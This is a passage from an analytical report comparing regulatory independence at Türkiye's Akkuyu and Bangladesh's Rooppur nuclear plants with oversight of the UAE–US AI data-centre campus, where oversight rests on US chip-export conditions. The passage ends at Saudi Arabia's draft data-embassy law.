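NDK expected the number at work to reach 54 by the end of 2022. Even if all 96 remaining students arrived and nobody left, they would fill fewer than three-fifths of the 170 vacancies.

There is good evidence that graduates join NDK, and the reviewers reported that it had kept its recruits after their studies. It is much less certain that they will stay. A graduate with a two-year master's degree must serve for four years, so most of the 29 could not have left freely by 2022, and the fact that they stayed is weak evidence of what they will do once the obligation ends. Many of these obligations end in the second half of the 2020s, just as the reactors are due to start. NDK's workforce plan did not analyse departures, and the reviewers suggested that it should. Civil servants cannot work for a company they regulated until three years after leaving, which makes Akkuyu Nuclear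 a less immediate competitor for these staff.

Akkuyu Nuclear trains the plant's operators. Turkish students spend a year learning Russian and five and a half years studying nuclear engineering in Moscow, train at Russian plants, and must then work at Akkuyu. By 2022, 220 had graduated and joined the company, along with 46 from a shorter master's programme. Star's *Enerji üretimi için geri sayım başladı* (June 2026) reported that Turkish specialists made up more than 40 per cent of Unit 1's staff of 1,930. The IRRS team had asked for a long-term target for Turkish employees in key positions, so that the plant could run safely "under any kind of circumstances". The 40 per cent figure does not show how many key positions Turkish specialists hold.

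### Sanctions, money and the first fuel

The phrase about circumstances was probably a diplomatic reference to the war in Ukraine. When one foreign corporation is a plant's owner, builder, lender and fuel supplier, sanctions on its country can disrupt all four roles at once. Türkiye's energy minister said in 2024 that the German company Siemens Energy had held back electrical switchgear, and Rosatom turned to a Chinese supplier. American authorities reportedly blocked about $2 billion that Russia was sending to pay for the project. The regulator, NDK, must approve the manufacturers of equipment that matters for safety, so replacing one late in construction means a new review under time pressure.

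The 2010 agreement set a target of having the first unit in service within seven years of the construction permits, or by about April 2025. Rosatom delivered the fuel in April 2023, more than three years before the reactor could use it. In June 2026 the energy ministry announced that workers had loaded 163 dummy fuel assemblies in a five-day rehearsal supervised by NDK, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu eyes first nuclear power by year-end*. Later that month Rosatom said construction was complete, as World Nuclear News' *Cold hydraulic tests under way at Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026) reported.

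Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, then planned to begin hot tests in July and load fuel in the autumn (Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026*, 2026). Hot tests bring the reactor's cooling system to operating temperature and pressure without real fuel. In late July Likhachev spoke of unspecified external challenges (Hürriyet Daily News' *Rosatom says Akkuyu plant enters final pre-start phase*). On 19 November, World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026) reported that the tests were still going on and that Likhachev now hoped to load fuel in December.

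NDK will inspect the unit after the tests and then decide whether to permit fuel loading. The IAEA had advised Türkiye to invite a follow-up review within two to four years of the 2022 mission, so by September 2026. That review would have allowed outsiders to check the new inspection programme before NDK's decision. On 28 October, the energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, announced that the first fuel would be loaded within a few weeks and that electricity would follow from 2027 (Arel, 2026, *Akkuyu’da ilk yakıt birkaç hafta içinde, elektrik 2027’de sisteme girecek*). Nothing suggests that he instructed NDK to agree, but he gave the date before the tests were finished, and his ministry takes NDK's budget to parliament.

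## Bangladesh: a regulator that delayed the first fuel loading

Bangladesh is building its first nuclear power plant at Rooppur, on the Ganges about 160 kilometres north-west of Dhaka. The two 1,200-megawatt reactors are Russian and of the same general type as Akkuyu's. As in Türkiye, the government announced a date for loading the first fuel, 7 April 2026, before the regulator had given permission. The Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA) had not issued the licence by that date, and loading began three weeks late.

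### A turnkey plant on a Russian loan

The government approved a Russian proposal for the Rooppur site in April 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bangladesh* (2026). The main contract, a turnkey contract worth $12.65 billion, followed in December 2015. Russia lends 90 per cent of the money at an interest rate capped at 4 per cent. Bangladesh owns the plant and owes the debt, whereas Akkuyu belongs to its supplier.

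Delay is therefore expensive for Bangladesh. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the project had spent about 81 per cent of its budget by spring 2026. If Bangladesh had drawn the loan in the same proportion, interest at the capped rate would come to about $1 million a day for the two units. Repayment of the principal starts in September 2028, even if the plant is earning nothing by then. The Bangladeshi government loses money when its own regulator asks for more time, which is much less true in Türkiye.

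The project was already very late, as the original plan had Unit 1 operating by December 2022. The pandemic, trouble paying Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and the 2024 uprising that brought down Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina had all delayed the work.

### Where BAERA sits

Until 2013 the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission, the state body that had been trying to build a plant for decades, also regulated nuclear safety. A 2012 law gave that job to the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA). BAERA existed almost three years before the main contract, which is better than the Philippines or Türkiye managed.

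The government made the most important choice, approving the Russian proposal, three years before the law that created BAERA. BAERA's only condition for the design was that it be proven and have a reference plant, and the commission then picked a Russian reactor modelled on Novovoronezh II. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) calls this approach technology-neutral, but the earlier approval had left little choice of technology.

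The commission owns the plant and holds its licence. A state company, Nuclear Power Plant Company Bangladesh Limited, will operate it, and Rosatom will maintain it for the first year. BAERA, the commission and the operating company all come under the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is responsible for delivering the project. The government appoints BAERA's chairman and four other members and must approve its regulations. BAERA submits its budget request through the science ministry but receives the money directly from the finance ministry. Licence fees make up about 60 per cent of its income.

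### What the reviewers found in 2022

Fifteen senior regulators from ten countries spent 12 days in Bangladesh in November and December 2022, while both units were under construction. They found strong support for BAERA at the top of government, but also found that its position inside the ministry did not meet the IAEA's requirement for independent decisions, because the plant's national importance could compromise BAERA's judgement in future. They recommended that the government remove that possibility.

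Another IRRS team had made no such recommendation in Türkiye two months earlier, although the Turkish regulator is also linked to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. This is probably because Türkiye's energy ministry coordinates a programme in which a Russian company builds and owns the plant, while Bangladesh's science ministry has to deliver the plant itself.

The reviewers were more positive about BAERA's conduct. The ground at Rooppur needed strengthening against earthquakes, and BAERA asked Bangladeshi and foreign experts to critique the proposed method. It then made its own assessment of their advice and required core samples, soil tests and long-term monitoring. Its staff also decided that the site needed a river barrier, because the river could change over the plant's lifetime. Both decisions concerned the site, the part of a safety case where a reference plant in Russia is least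 useful.

BAERA had sent the plant's licence holder several enforcement notices since 2016, and nobody had appealed against any of them. Its staff told the reviewers that no dispute with any licence holder had ever led to an appeal. The notices may all have been sound, or none may yet have had consequences serious enough to be worth contesting.

BAERA had filled 147 of its 164 approved posts, or 90 per cent, against 55 per cent at the Turkish regulator. This comparison makes BAERA look better staffed than it was, because it had so few approved posts. The same 147 people also oversaw a research reactor and more than 4,800 medical and industrial radiation facilities.

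Thirteen inspectors covered the plant. One lived at the site, and six others worked there in 15-day rotations. BAERA had hired six plant inspectors in 2015, and only the resident inspector remained. When the reviewers watched an inspection, the resident inspector had more than five years' experience, while his colleagues had between seven months and two and a half years. The team was short of expertise in metallurgy, welding and the testing of finished welds, which is a serious gap at a site where builders are still joining pipes. Promotion up to the level of director depended mainly on seniority, which probably gave able young engineers less reason to stay.

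BAERA makes up for these gaps with help from VO Safety, the technical support organisation of the Russian nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor. VO Safety reviews safety documents, supports inspections, trains BAERA's staff and checks pressure equipment during manufacture. BAERA's staff read each safety submission first and may ask Bangladeshi universities for comments. VO Safety then reviews it independently, and BAERA makes the decision.

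BAERA chose this arrangement partly to avoid conflicts of interest. For work on the plant, it hires only Russia's regulator, that regulator's support organisation VO Safety, and the regulators of other countries. This rule excludes commercial consultants who might also be working for Rosatom, but VO Safety belongs to the Russian state, which also owns Rosatom and lends the money for the plant. The UAE's regulator used Korean safety reviews but hired its contractors in the United States and Europe.

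The IAEA team praised the on-the-job training that VO Safety gave at the site, but warned that BAERA needed enough knowledge to understand the advice it received. BAERA could show examples of how it had judged VO Safety's work, but had no written procedure for doing so.

By the end of 2022, BAERA had enacted no regulations under the 2012 law. The main rules dated from 1997. They allow BAERA to fill gaps with IAEA standards and, where those are not enough, with another country's rules. BAERA applied IAEA requirements first, then relied heavily on Russian codes and used some American ones. Where two rules conflicted, it followed the more conservative one. The reviewers thought mixing codes built on different principles could be difficult. The margins in an engineering code are meant to work together, so taking the strictest figure from each of several codes doesn't necessarily produce the safest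 design.

BAERA expected to have new rules in 2023. In 2025, Md Shafiqul Islam, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Dhaka, wrote in *What must change before Rooppur nuclear plant goes live* that Bangladesh had yet to develop most of the regulations it needed to operate the plant. He also noted that the owner, the operator and the regulator were all still under one ministry, and argued that BAERA should report to the prime minister, the president or a different ministry.

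### Operators trained in Russia

Rosatom does much of the training. By the end of 2019, more than 500 Bangladeshis had done internships at Novovoronezh II, the reference plant. In *Rooppur's journey from vision to reality*, the operating company's managing director, Zahedul Hasan, told Kundu that the company had completed more than 1,000 training activities in Russia, a count of activities rather than people. More than 1,500 other staff were gaining practical experience in May 2026.

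Far fewer of them are licensed to run the reactor. BAERA requires individual authorisation for 25 kinds of post, and each permit lasts two years, after which the holder must be examined again. It had licensed 52 people when it approved fuel loading (Hasan gave a figure of 51 in May). These examinations give BAERA some control over training that the supplier provides, as long as its examiners know the reactor well enough to fail a candidate. Hasan expected that the operator would also find it hard to keep skilled staff.

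Bangladesh gets outside help from India as well as Russia. BAERA signed an agreement with India's nuclear regulator in 2017 to exchange technical information, and an Indian government training centre advises the commission on construction and operation. Islam considers dependence on either country costly and slow, and wants Bangladesh to create its own support organisation.

### April 2026, day by day

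The first fuel arrived at Rooppur in September 2023. Project officials planned to load it in November 2025, then on 25 December, then in early March 2026, and missed each date. *Nuclear Patience* (Hossain, 2025) attributed the December postponement to unfinished technical checks and regulatory clearances.

In August 2025 an IAEA team of 14 experts reviewed the plant's readiness to operate and recommended, among other things, improving fire safety. From 7 to 20 November, BAERA inspected the plant with VO Safety and Rostechnadzor. DigiBanglaTech's *Fuel Loading at Rooppur Nuclear Plant Delayed Over Fire Safety Licensing Issues* (2026) reports that this inspection produced 257 observations. According to The New Nation's *RNPP at threshold of nuclear fuel loading*, fuel loading also required a report from VO Safety and approvals from the plant's Russian designers and Russia's Kurchatov Institute.

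Rosatom proposed 7 April for the first fuel loading, and the ministry adopted that date. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman, whose government had taken office in February, and President Vladimir Putin were to launch it by video link.

- **31 March.** Officials held high-level meetings at the ministry late into the night.
- **1 April.** The project director confirmed that loading could not begin on 7 April because BAERA had not given its clearance. An official at the science ministry told The Financial Express, in *Fuel loading into Rooppur N power plant stalls again*, that the plant's fire-fighting preparations were among several things not completed satisfactorily. Zahedul Hasan said that some items needed testing again. BAERA's chairman, Mahmudul Hasan, described the change as "only for a few days".
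- **Early April.** A team was due to inspect fire safety at the site within three days. The ministry's top civil servant, Anwar Hossain, said that loading "depends entirely on the regulatory authority's clearance" and gave no new date. Officials at the commission, however, already expected to start by the end of the month.
- **7 April.** The planned launch day passed without a licence.
- **16 April.** In the evening, BAERA's chairman handed the licence to the head of the commission, along with the operating company's authorisation and the individual staff licences. Zahedul Hasan said that the plant now had its fire safety clearance.
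- **28 April.** Loading began with a ceremony, which the commission streamed live.

On 16 April, BAERA granted a commissioning licence, which allowed the operator to load fuel and begin tests. Routine operation needs a separate licence, so World Nuclear News' *Operating licence issued for Bangladesh's first nuclear power unit* gives the wrong impression.

### The plant since April

Workers finished loading the 163 fuel assemblies on 12 May, after 15 days instead of the expected 45. The next step was criticality, when a reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Project officials had expected this about two months after loading, or around mid-July, but it happened on 11 October.

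BAERA began its inspection for this step in late July. *Rooppur's first reactor gets criticality approval, raising hopes of December grid power* (2026) reports that its approval then had to wait while Russian specialists repaired the valves that automatically relieve excess pressure. The system then passed its tests, and BAERA gave permission on 8 October. It cleared the unit to start raising power on 29 October, according to *Rooppur's first unit cleared to begin power startup* (2026).

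Officials hoped for a trial supply of electricity by late December, followed by seven or eight months of trial operation at varying power. BAERA must license that trial separately. Fuel for Unit 2 has begun to arrive, and *Rooppur receives last 12 fuel assemblies, completing two-year stock for plant* (2026) reports that the deliveries ended on 1 December.

In July, The Daily Observer (2026) reported that Bangladesh had not yet settled an electricity tariff, a final agreement on removing spent fuel, or the contracts for operation and maintenance. Those contracts matter to a regulator because they determine who will look after the plant once Rosatom's first year ends.

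### Did the regulator make the project wait?

BAERA appears to have resisted pressure to approve the first fuel loading on schedule. Rosatom and the ministry had picked a date, Prime Minister Rahman and President Putin were due to appear, and Bangladesh was short of electricity. BAERA did not issue the licence, and the launch did not happen. The ministry accepted this in public. When BAERA's chairman finally granted the licence, he acknowledged that delays were "causing losses for the country". *RNPP moves closer to power production*, in The New Nation, reported him as saying that critical issues had needed more time. At the equivalent stage in the 1980s, by contrast, the Philippine commission was handing out pamphlets in favour of its plant.

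The delay can also be read more sceptically. BAERA issued the licence nine days after the planned launch, under heavy political pressure, and the project had already missed three loading dates. Ministry officials quoted in The Daily Star's *Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant gets commissioning license for first unit's fuel loading* called the faults in the fire-extinguishing system minor. If they were right, BAERA needed little courage to wait for a repair that everyone knew would take a few days. The chairman also said on 16 April that all stakeholders had agreed to go ahead, an odd reassurance from a regulator, since its decision should not need their agreement.

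It is also unclear whether BAERA caused the delay. DigiBanglaTech reported that the fire service wanted further inspections before the final licence. BAERA may have asked for these, or it may only have been waiting for another agency's certificate. The same uncertainty applies to the Russian approvals, because a late report from VO Safety would have delayed the licence whatever BAERA's own staff thought.

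The wait over the valves was much longer, at up to three months, but it is no better as a test of the regulator's independence. Rosatom had as much reason as anyone to repair the pressure-relief valves, since no operator wants to start a reactor without working ones. A regulator's independence is visible only when the supplier says something is safe enough and the regulator disagrees, and neither episode shows such a disagreement.

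I would not go as far as the sceptics, because the ministry could have pressed for a licence that left the fire problems for later, and no such licence had appeared by 7 April. The episode is fair evidence that BAERA's signature is necessary and does not automatically follow from a prime minister's schedule, but weak evidence that BAERA would hold out for months or against the advice of its Russian reviewers.

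### The documents that would settle it

| Document | Would suggest that BAERA made the project wait | Would suggest that the delay shows little |
|---|---|---|
| The 257 observations, with the date on which BAERA closed each | Serious items were open on 7 April, and BAERA closed them on evidence by 16 April | Only trivial items were open, or serious ones stayed open after the licence |
| BAERA's letters to the commission, late March to 16 April | BAERA gave its own safety reasons for refusing | BAERA only listed certificates it had not received |
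| The fire service's report and clearance | BAERA asked for the new inspection | The fire service acted on its own |
| VO Safety's report on readiness for loading | It supported loading by 7 April, and BAERA still said no | It arrived after 7 April, or BAERA copied its conclusions |
| The licence and its conditions | Loading depended on finished repairs | BAERA put off unfinished repairs to a later stage |
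| Minutes of the ministry's meetings | Officials waited for BAERA's verdict before choosing a date | Officials chose the new date first |

VO Safety's report would be the most useful, because only it could show BAERA reaching a different conclusion from the reviewers it relies on. Bangladeshi citizens are unlikely to see it. The 2022 reviewers found that BAERA did not tell the public about its enforcement actions and had no formal way to consult people about its decisions.

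The minutes may be easier to get. Senior officials told the same reviewers that government protocol requires all meetings to have minutes and the minutes to be public. If that was followed on the night of 31 March, anyone could check what the ministry asked of BAERA a week before the launch.

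## The UAE–US AI campus: large computing under supplier-state conditions

The UAE created a nuclear regulator before it chose a reactor supplier. The first cluster of its AI campus alone should cost $30 billion, compared with roughly $20 billion for the four reactors at Barakah. But no Emirati authority has identified itself as the campus's regulator, and most of the visible oversight comes from conditions the United States attaches to the chips.

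### Nineteen months to the first buildings

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan and President Donald Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI group G42 would build 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles and operate them with American companies. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site, so those companies could serve a large market from there with little network delay. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power, and the nuclear share would presumably come from Barakah.

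Construction of the first cluster, a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. Builders completed 200 megawatts by December 2026, less than 19 months after the announcement. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the planned campus, and finished buildings may still lack some of their chips. A regulator founded on the day of the announcement would have had less than a sixth as long to prepare as the country's nuclear regulator had before the first reactor loaded fuel.

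*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), on the Emirati president's website, lists most of the partners. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* describes the part played by G42's subsidiary Khazna, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) describes Microsoft's role.

| Company | Home state | Part in the campus |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Leads the whole campus; Khazna is developing Stargate UAE |
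| OpenAI and Oracle | United States | Operate Stargate UAE |
| Nvidia | United States | Supplies the chips, its GB300 systems |
| Cisco | United States | Provides network security and connections |
| SoftBank | Japan | Partner in the project |
| Microsoft | United States | Owns shares in G42; was negotiating in September 2025 to rent capacity |

In September 2025 G42 was also talking to Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI about renting space, but none of them had signed. It wanted to buy some chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to depend less on Nvidia. All three are American companies, so G42 would still depend on the same supplier state.

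Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, the company leading the project, according to The Straits Times. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the president, and he chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which shapes AI policy in the emirate, where the campus stands. Anyone appointed to regulate the campus would need to be willing to refuse him. At Barakah, the state company and the regulator at least had separate boards.

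### What the United States asks for

American officials first wanted G42 to break with its Chinese suppliers. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia because it feared they would end up in China. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied some of its servers (Fortune, 2023). G42 then removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. It also said it would not deal with any company on the US export control list.

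These concessions did not bring chips quickly. In late 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that Microsoft was still waiting in September for licences to ship some components for its G42 deal. The UAE government made its own pledge to cut AI ties with China alongside a promise to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States.

The security conditions are harder to trace. The United States authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips on 19 November 2025, the date given in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Judging by the power that similar Nvidia systems draw elsewhere, these would need very roughly 45 to 70 megawatts, or at most about a third of the first phase. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting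 requirements" but did not list them. It added that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that officials had not settled every detail when they announced the approval. Two months later, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy note from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, was still raising the idea of making the requirements public.

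G42 has published more about its security than the US government has. Its statement describes a "Regulated Technology Environment", a controlled section of its computing where advanced American chips must operate. There, the company says, it screens staff, restricts physical and network access, keeps the regulated machines separate, and logs activity continuously. G42 describes these controls as "aligned with" the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures for federal computer systems. This is a weaker claim than having passed an independent audit against the catalogue.

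The parties negotiated these terms, and few outsiders can compare them with what other buyers accepted. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule but has applied many of its controls, including customer checks, deal by deal. The rule would at least have made similar conditions public.

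### The July 2026 list

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed the system. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Some of those on the list can also use a licence exception for other sensitive goods, including certain military items and data-centre equipment.

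| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Licence exception for other goods | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
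| MGX, an Emirati company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The US Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives Emirati authorities no part in the decision, so the UAE does not choose which companies in its territory may receive chips without a licence.

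*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a meaningful liberalisation but notes that every end user, not just the buyer, must be on the list. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all types of goods, each of which would have given officials a chance to add or tighten a condition.

The rule sets no security or reporting standard for the chips that listed companies receive, but it keeps the restrictions elsewhere in US export law on certain users and uses. BIS also considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" before adding it to the list. It is unclear whether the November 2025 requirements also cover the chips that G42 now receives without a licence. Either way, American leverage over G42 has moved from individual shipments to G42's place on the list, which expires.

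To keep that place, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again like anyone else. The Next Web reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. It also said that the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and still had no permanent permission to buy chips.

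### Who may rent, and who checks

The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments promised to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which establish who is renting the computing. The July rule covers companies that receive chips and does not list the customers who may rent time on them. Chinese customers are the main exception. Since November 2026, a data centre that provides significant computing to companies based in China has needed a US licence for its chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For most other customers, such as an Indian bank or a European start-up, the cloud provider makes the first check.

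BIS has committed to monitoring G42's compliance with the 2025 conditions. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, where it works with local authorities to stop smugglers from passing American goods on to other countries. Preventing smuggling does not require knowing how a data centre's staff handle model weights.

To make checking easier, G42 announced that it intended to build a "common operating picture", a system that would verify where its American chips are and who controls them, and to use cryptography to track what the regulated clusters are doing. The Next Web wrote that G42 had built American-specified monitoring into its data centres in February 2026, but this seems to go further than the evidence supports. The US State Department, describing a meeting with the UAE on 26 March, called the controlled environment "already operational" but said that G42 and its partners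 were still "exploring" the common operating picture (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent oversight role for independent third parties. The consultancy helped to design G42's controlled environment, and the paper tells readers to weigh its analysis in light of that interest. It leaves three important questions open: who would accredit the checkers, how to prevent conflicts of interest, and who would be liable for a mistake. Nuclear newcomers face the first two whenever a regulator hires a technical support organisation, but the UAE has no equivalent regulator to hire the checkers.

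### What Emirati authorities can do

Several Emirati bodies have a say over parts of the campus. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Abu Dhabi created in 2024, develops the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The federal government has a ministry for advanced technology. The UAE also controls trade in sensitive goods, so Emirati officials can presumably stop chips from leaving the country unlawfully. BIS praised this system of controls when it relaxed the American rules. G42 developed its controlled environment under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments, but did not name the Emirati officials involved.

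Under ordinary law, a builder also needs land, construction permits and a grid connection, and the offices that grant them can in principle refuse. A 2021 federal law protects personal data that companies hold, but it excludes government data. None of these rules creates an operating licence for AI data centres, with standards that the operator must meet and an inspector who can suspend work when it does not.

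No Emirati body appears to have that power. Neither the American rule nor the announcements by G42 and the two governments identify one, although unpublished terms between the governments may. The president or his brother could probably stop the campus with a phone call, but such an order would not have to follow a published standard, and the operator or a worried neighbour would have no formal decision to appeal against. It is also unlikely to come before a problem is obvious.

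Shutting down the campus will become harder as the country comes to depend on it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. If a regulator then asked for a shutdown, it would be asking the government to interrupt its own services.

### The attacks and the new plan

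The war with Iran exposed a danger that the chip conditions barely address. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging the Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. The site's location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had also come under attack.

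Reuters described a change of plan in September, in the report that The Straits Times carried. Six people familiar with the matter told the agency that the UAE was revising the project. Four of them said that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one site. The first phase would go ahead where it was, with some added protection. The measures under discussion were:

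- air defences, including interceptors and jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling
- underground buildings
- sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

The Reuters report does not establish who decided this. Its sources, who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, spoke only of Emirati officials and authorities. Reuters could not find out how close those authorities were to a final plan. The advanced technology ministry did not respond to questions, and G42 said work was progressing as planned, with details under "continuous review". Sheikh Tahnoon probably had a large say, given the positions he holds, but this is an inference. The report does not mention a regulator.

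Spreading out the campus would limit how much of it one missile strike could destroy. But operators would have more perimeters to guard, and someone would have to verify chips in more places. The new sites might also lie in other emirates, where an Abu Dhabi council has no authority. A campus spread across emirates would therefore need a federal regulator, as the country's nuclear plant has. Nagraj reports that the campus's developer is already due to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, although nothing connects it to the redesign.

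The secrecy is understandable in wartime, but it gives residents near a new site little chance to learn that it is a target. Barakah had resident inspectors and an IAEA review after its drone strike, whereas for the damaged data centres, outsiders had only Amazon's own updates.

### Whether American conditions are enough

People who think American conditions supply the necessary oversight can point to the changes G42 has already made to meet them. It gave up Huawei equipment, built a controlled environment and offered to let others verify where its chips are. A new Emirati regulator would have struggled to get any of that from a company controlled by the president's brother. The American threat to withhold chips is also credible, because G42 will keep needing new ones.

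Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said G42's monitoring plan could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Helberg's government negotiated the partnership and Al Kaissi's company profits from it, so neither is neutral. Their side still has a good argument. Anyone who steals model weights in Abu Dhabi can harm Emiratis as well as Americans, so conditions written for American security also protect some people in the UAE.

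The opposing view is that the conditions protect American interests and leave the Emirati public without a regulator. The July rule supports this view, since BIS judges applicants by "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The grid, water use and warnings to residents after an attack are outside the rule's scope. The United States behaved in the same way as a nuclear supplier in 1980, when its regulator licensed the export of the Bataan reactor without reviewing the reactor's safety for Filipinos.

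The gap is widest when the risk comes from the Emirati state itself. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that Gulf governments could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. The July list lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, buy the chips without a licence. American officials might object if those agencies helped China, but they have much less reason to object if the agencies monitored Emirati citizens. A domestic regulator would probably not stop a determined security service either, but it could require operators to keep records that a court or a later government might examine.

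American critics of the Gulf agreements mostly want better protection for the United States. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) objects that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for formal governance and oversight of such deals so that they produce a durable competitive advantage. Meeting all these demands might improve chip security, but Emiratis would still have no authority of their own to turn to.

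Supplier conditions also change with the supplier's politics. In less than three years, American policy on the UAE went from an effective ban on the best chips to a list of buyers who need no licence. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* alleges that the reasons were partly corrupt. It reports that investors linked to the UAE and backed by its national security adviser put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration, and it lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The report comes from the opposition party, and the order of events does not prove an exchange. Even so, a host that relies on another state's officials to set its safety conditions has no remedy if those officials have other motives.

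On balance, the American conditions are a reasonable defence against smuggling, theft and Chinese access, though a weaker one since July. They were not designed to do the rest of a regulator's job. The UAE could do much of that work at little cost, because G42 is developing access logs, staff screening and location checks to meet the American conditions, and an Emirati inspector would need the same records.

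The April 2027 deadline could make such an inspector both more necessary and easier to appoint. If American companies buy a majority of G42, foreigners will control the campus's builder as well as its operators and chips, much as Rosatom controls the plant at Akkuyu. Türkiye at least has an authority that can refuse Akkuyu permission to load fuel. But the sale would also spare an Emirati regulator from confronting a company controlled by the president's brother.

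## Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign-governed data centres

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would explicitly allow another state's law to apply inside a data centre on Saudi soil, an arrangement known as a data embassy. In the UAE, by contrast, American rules reach the campus through conditions on chips. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, presented the data embassy idea at Davos in early 2025, according to Tayara's *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*. The technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the draft on 14 April 2025 for a month of public comment.

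The draft law determines whose law governs a data centre and the material inside it. It does not regulate AI, so its title is misleading. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, points out that "AI" appears only in the title and that the text refers to "advanced technologies" instead.

### Three kinds of hub

A hub is either a whole data centre or a physically isolated, clearly marked part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) describe the three kinds of hub.

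| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One foreign government, the "guest country" | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of a Saudi-incorporated service provider |
| Legal basis | Agreement between the two states | The same, plus an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state |
| Law governing the content | Guest country's | Guest country's | That of the "designated foreign state", where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
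| Who runs it | Guest country | Operator, whose compliance the guest country must ensure | Service provider |
| Immunity from Saudi officials | For staff, premises, communications, data and technology | Similar, unless the parties agree otherwise, but the wording is unclear | None |

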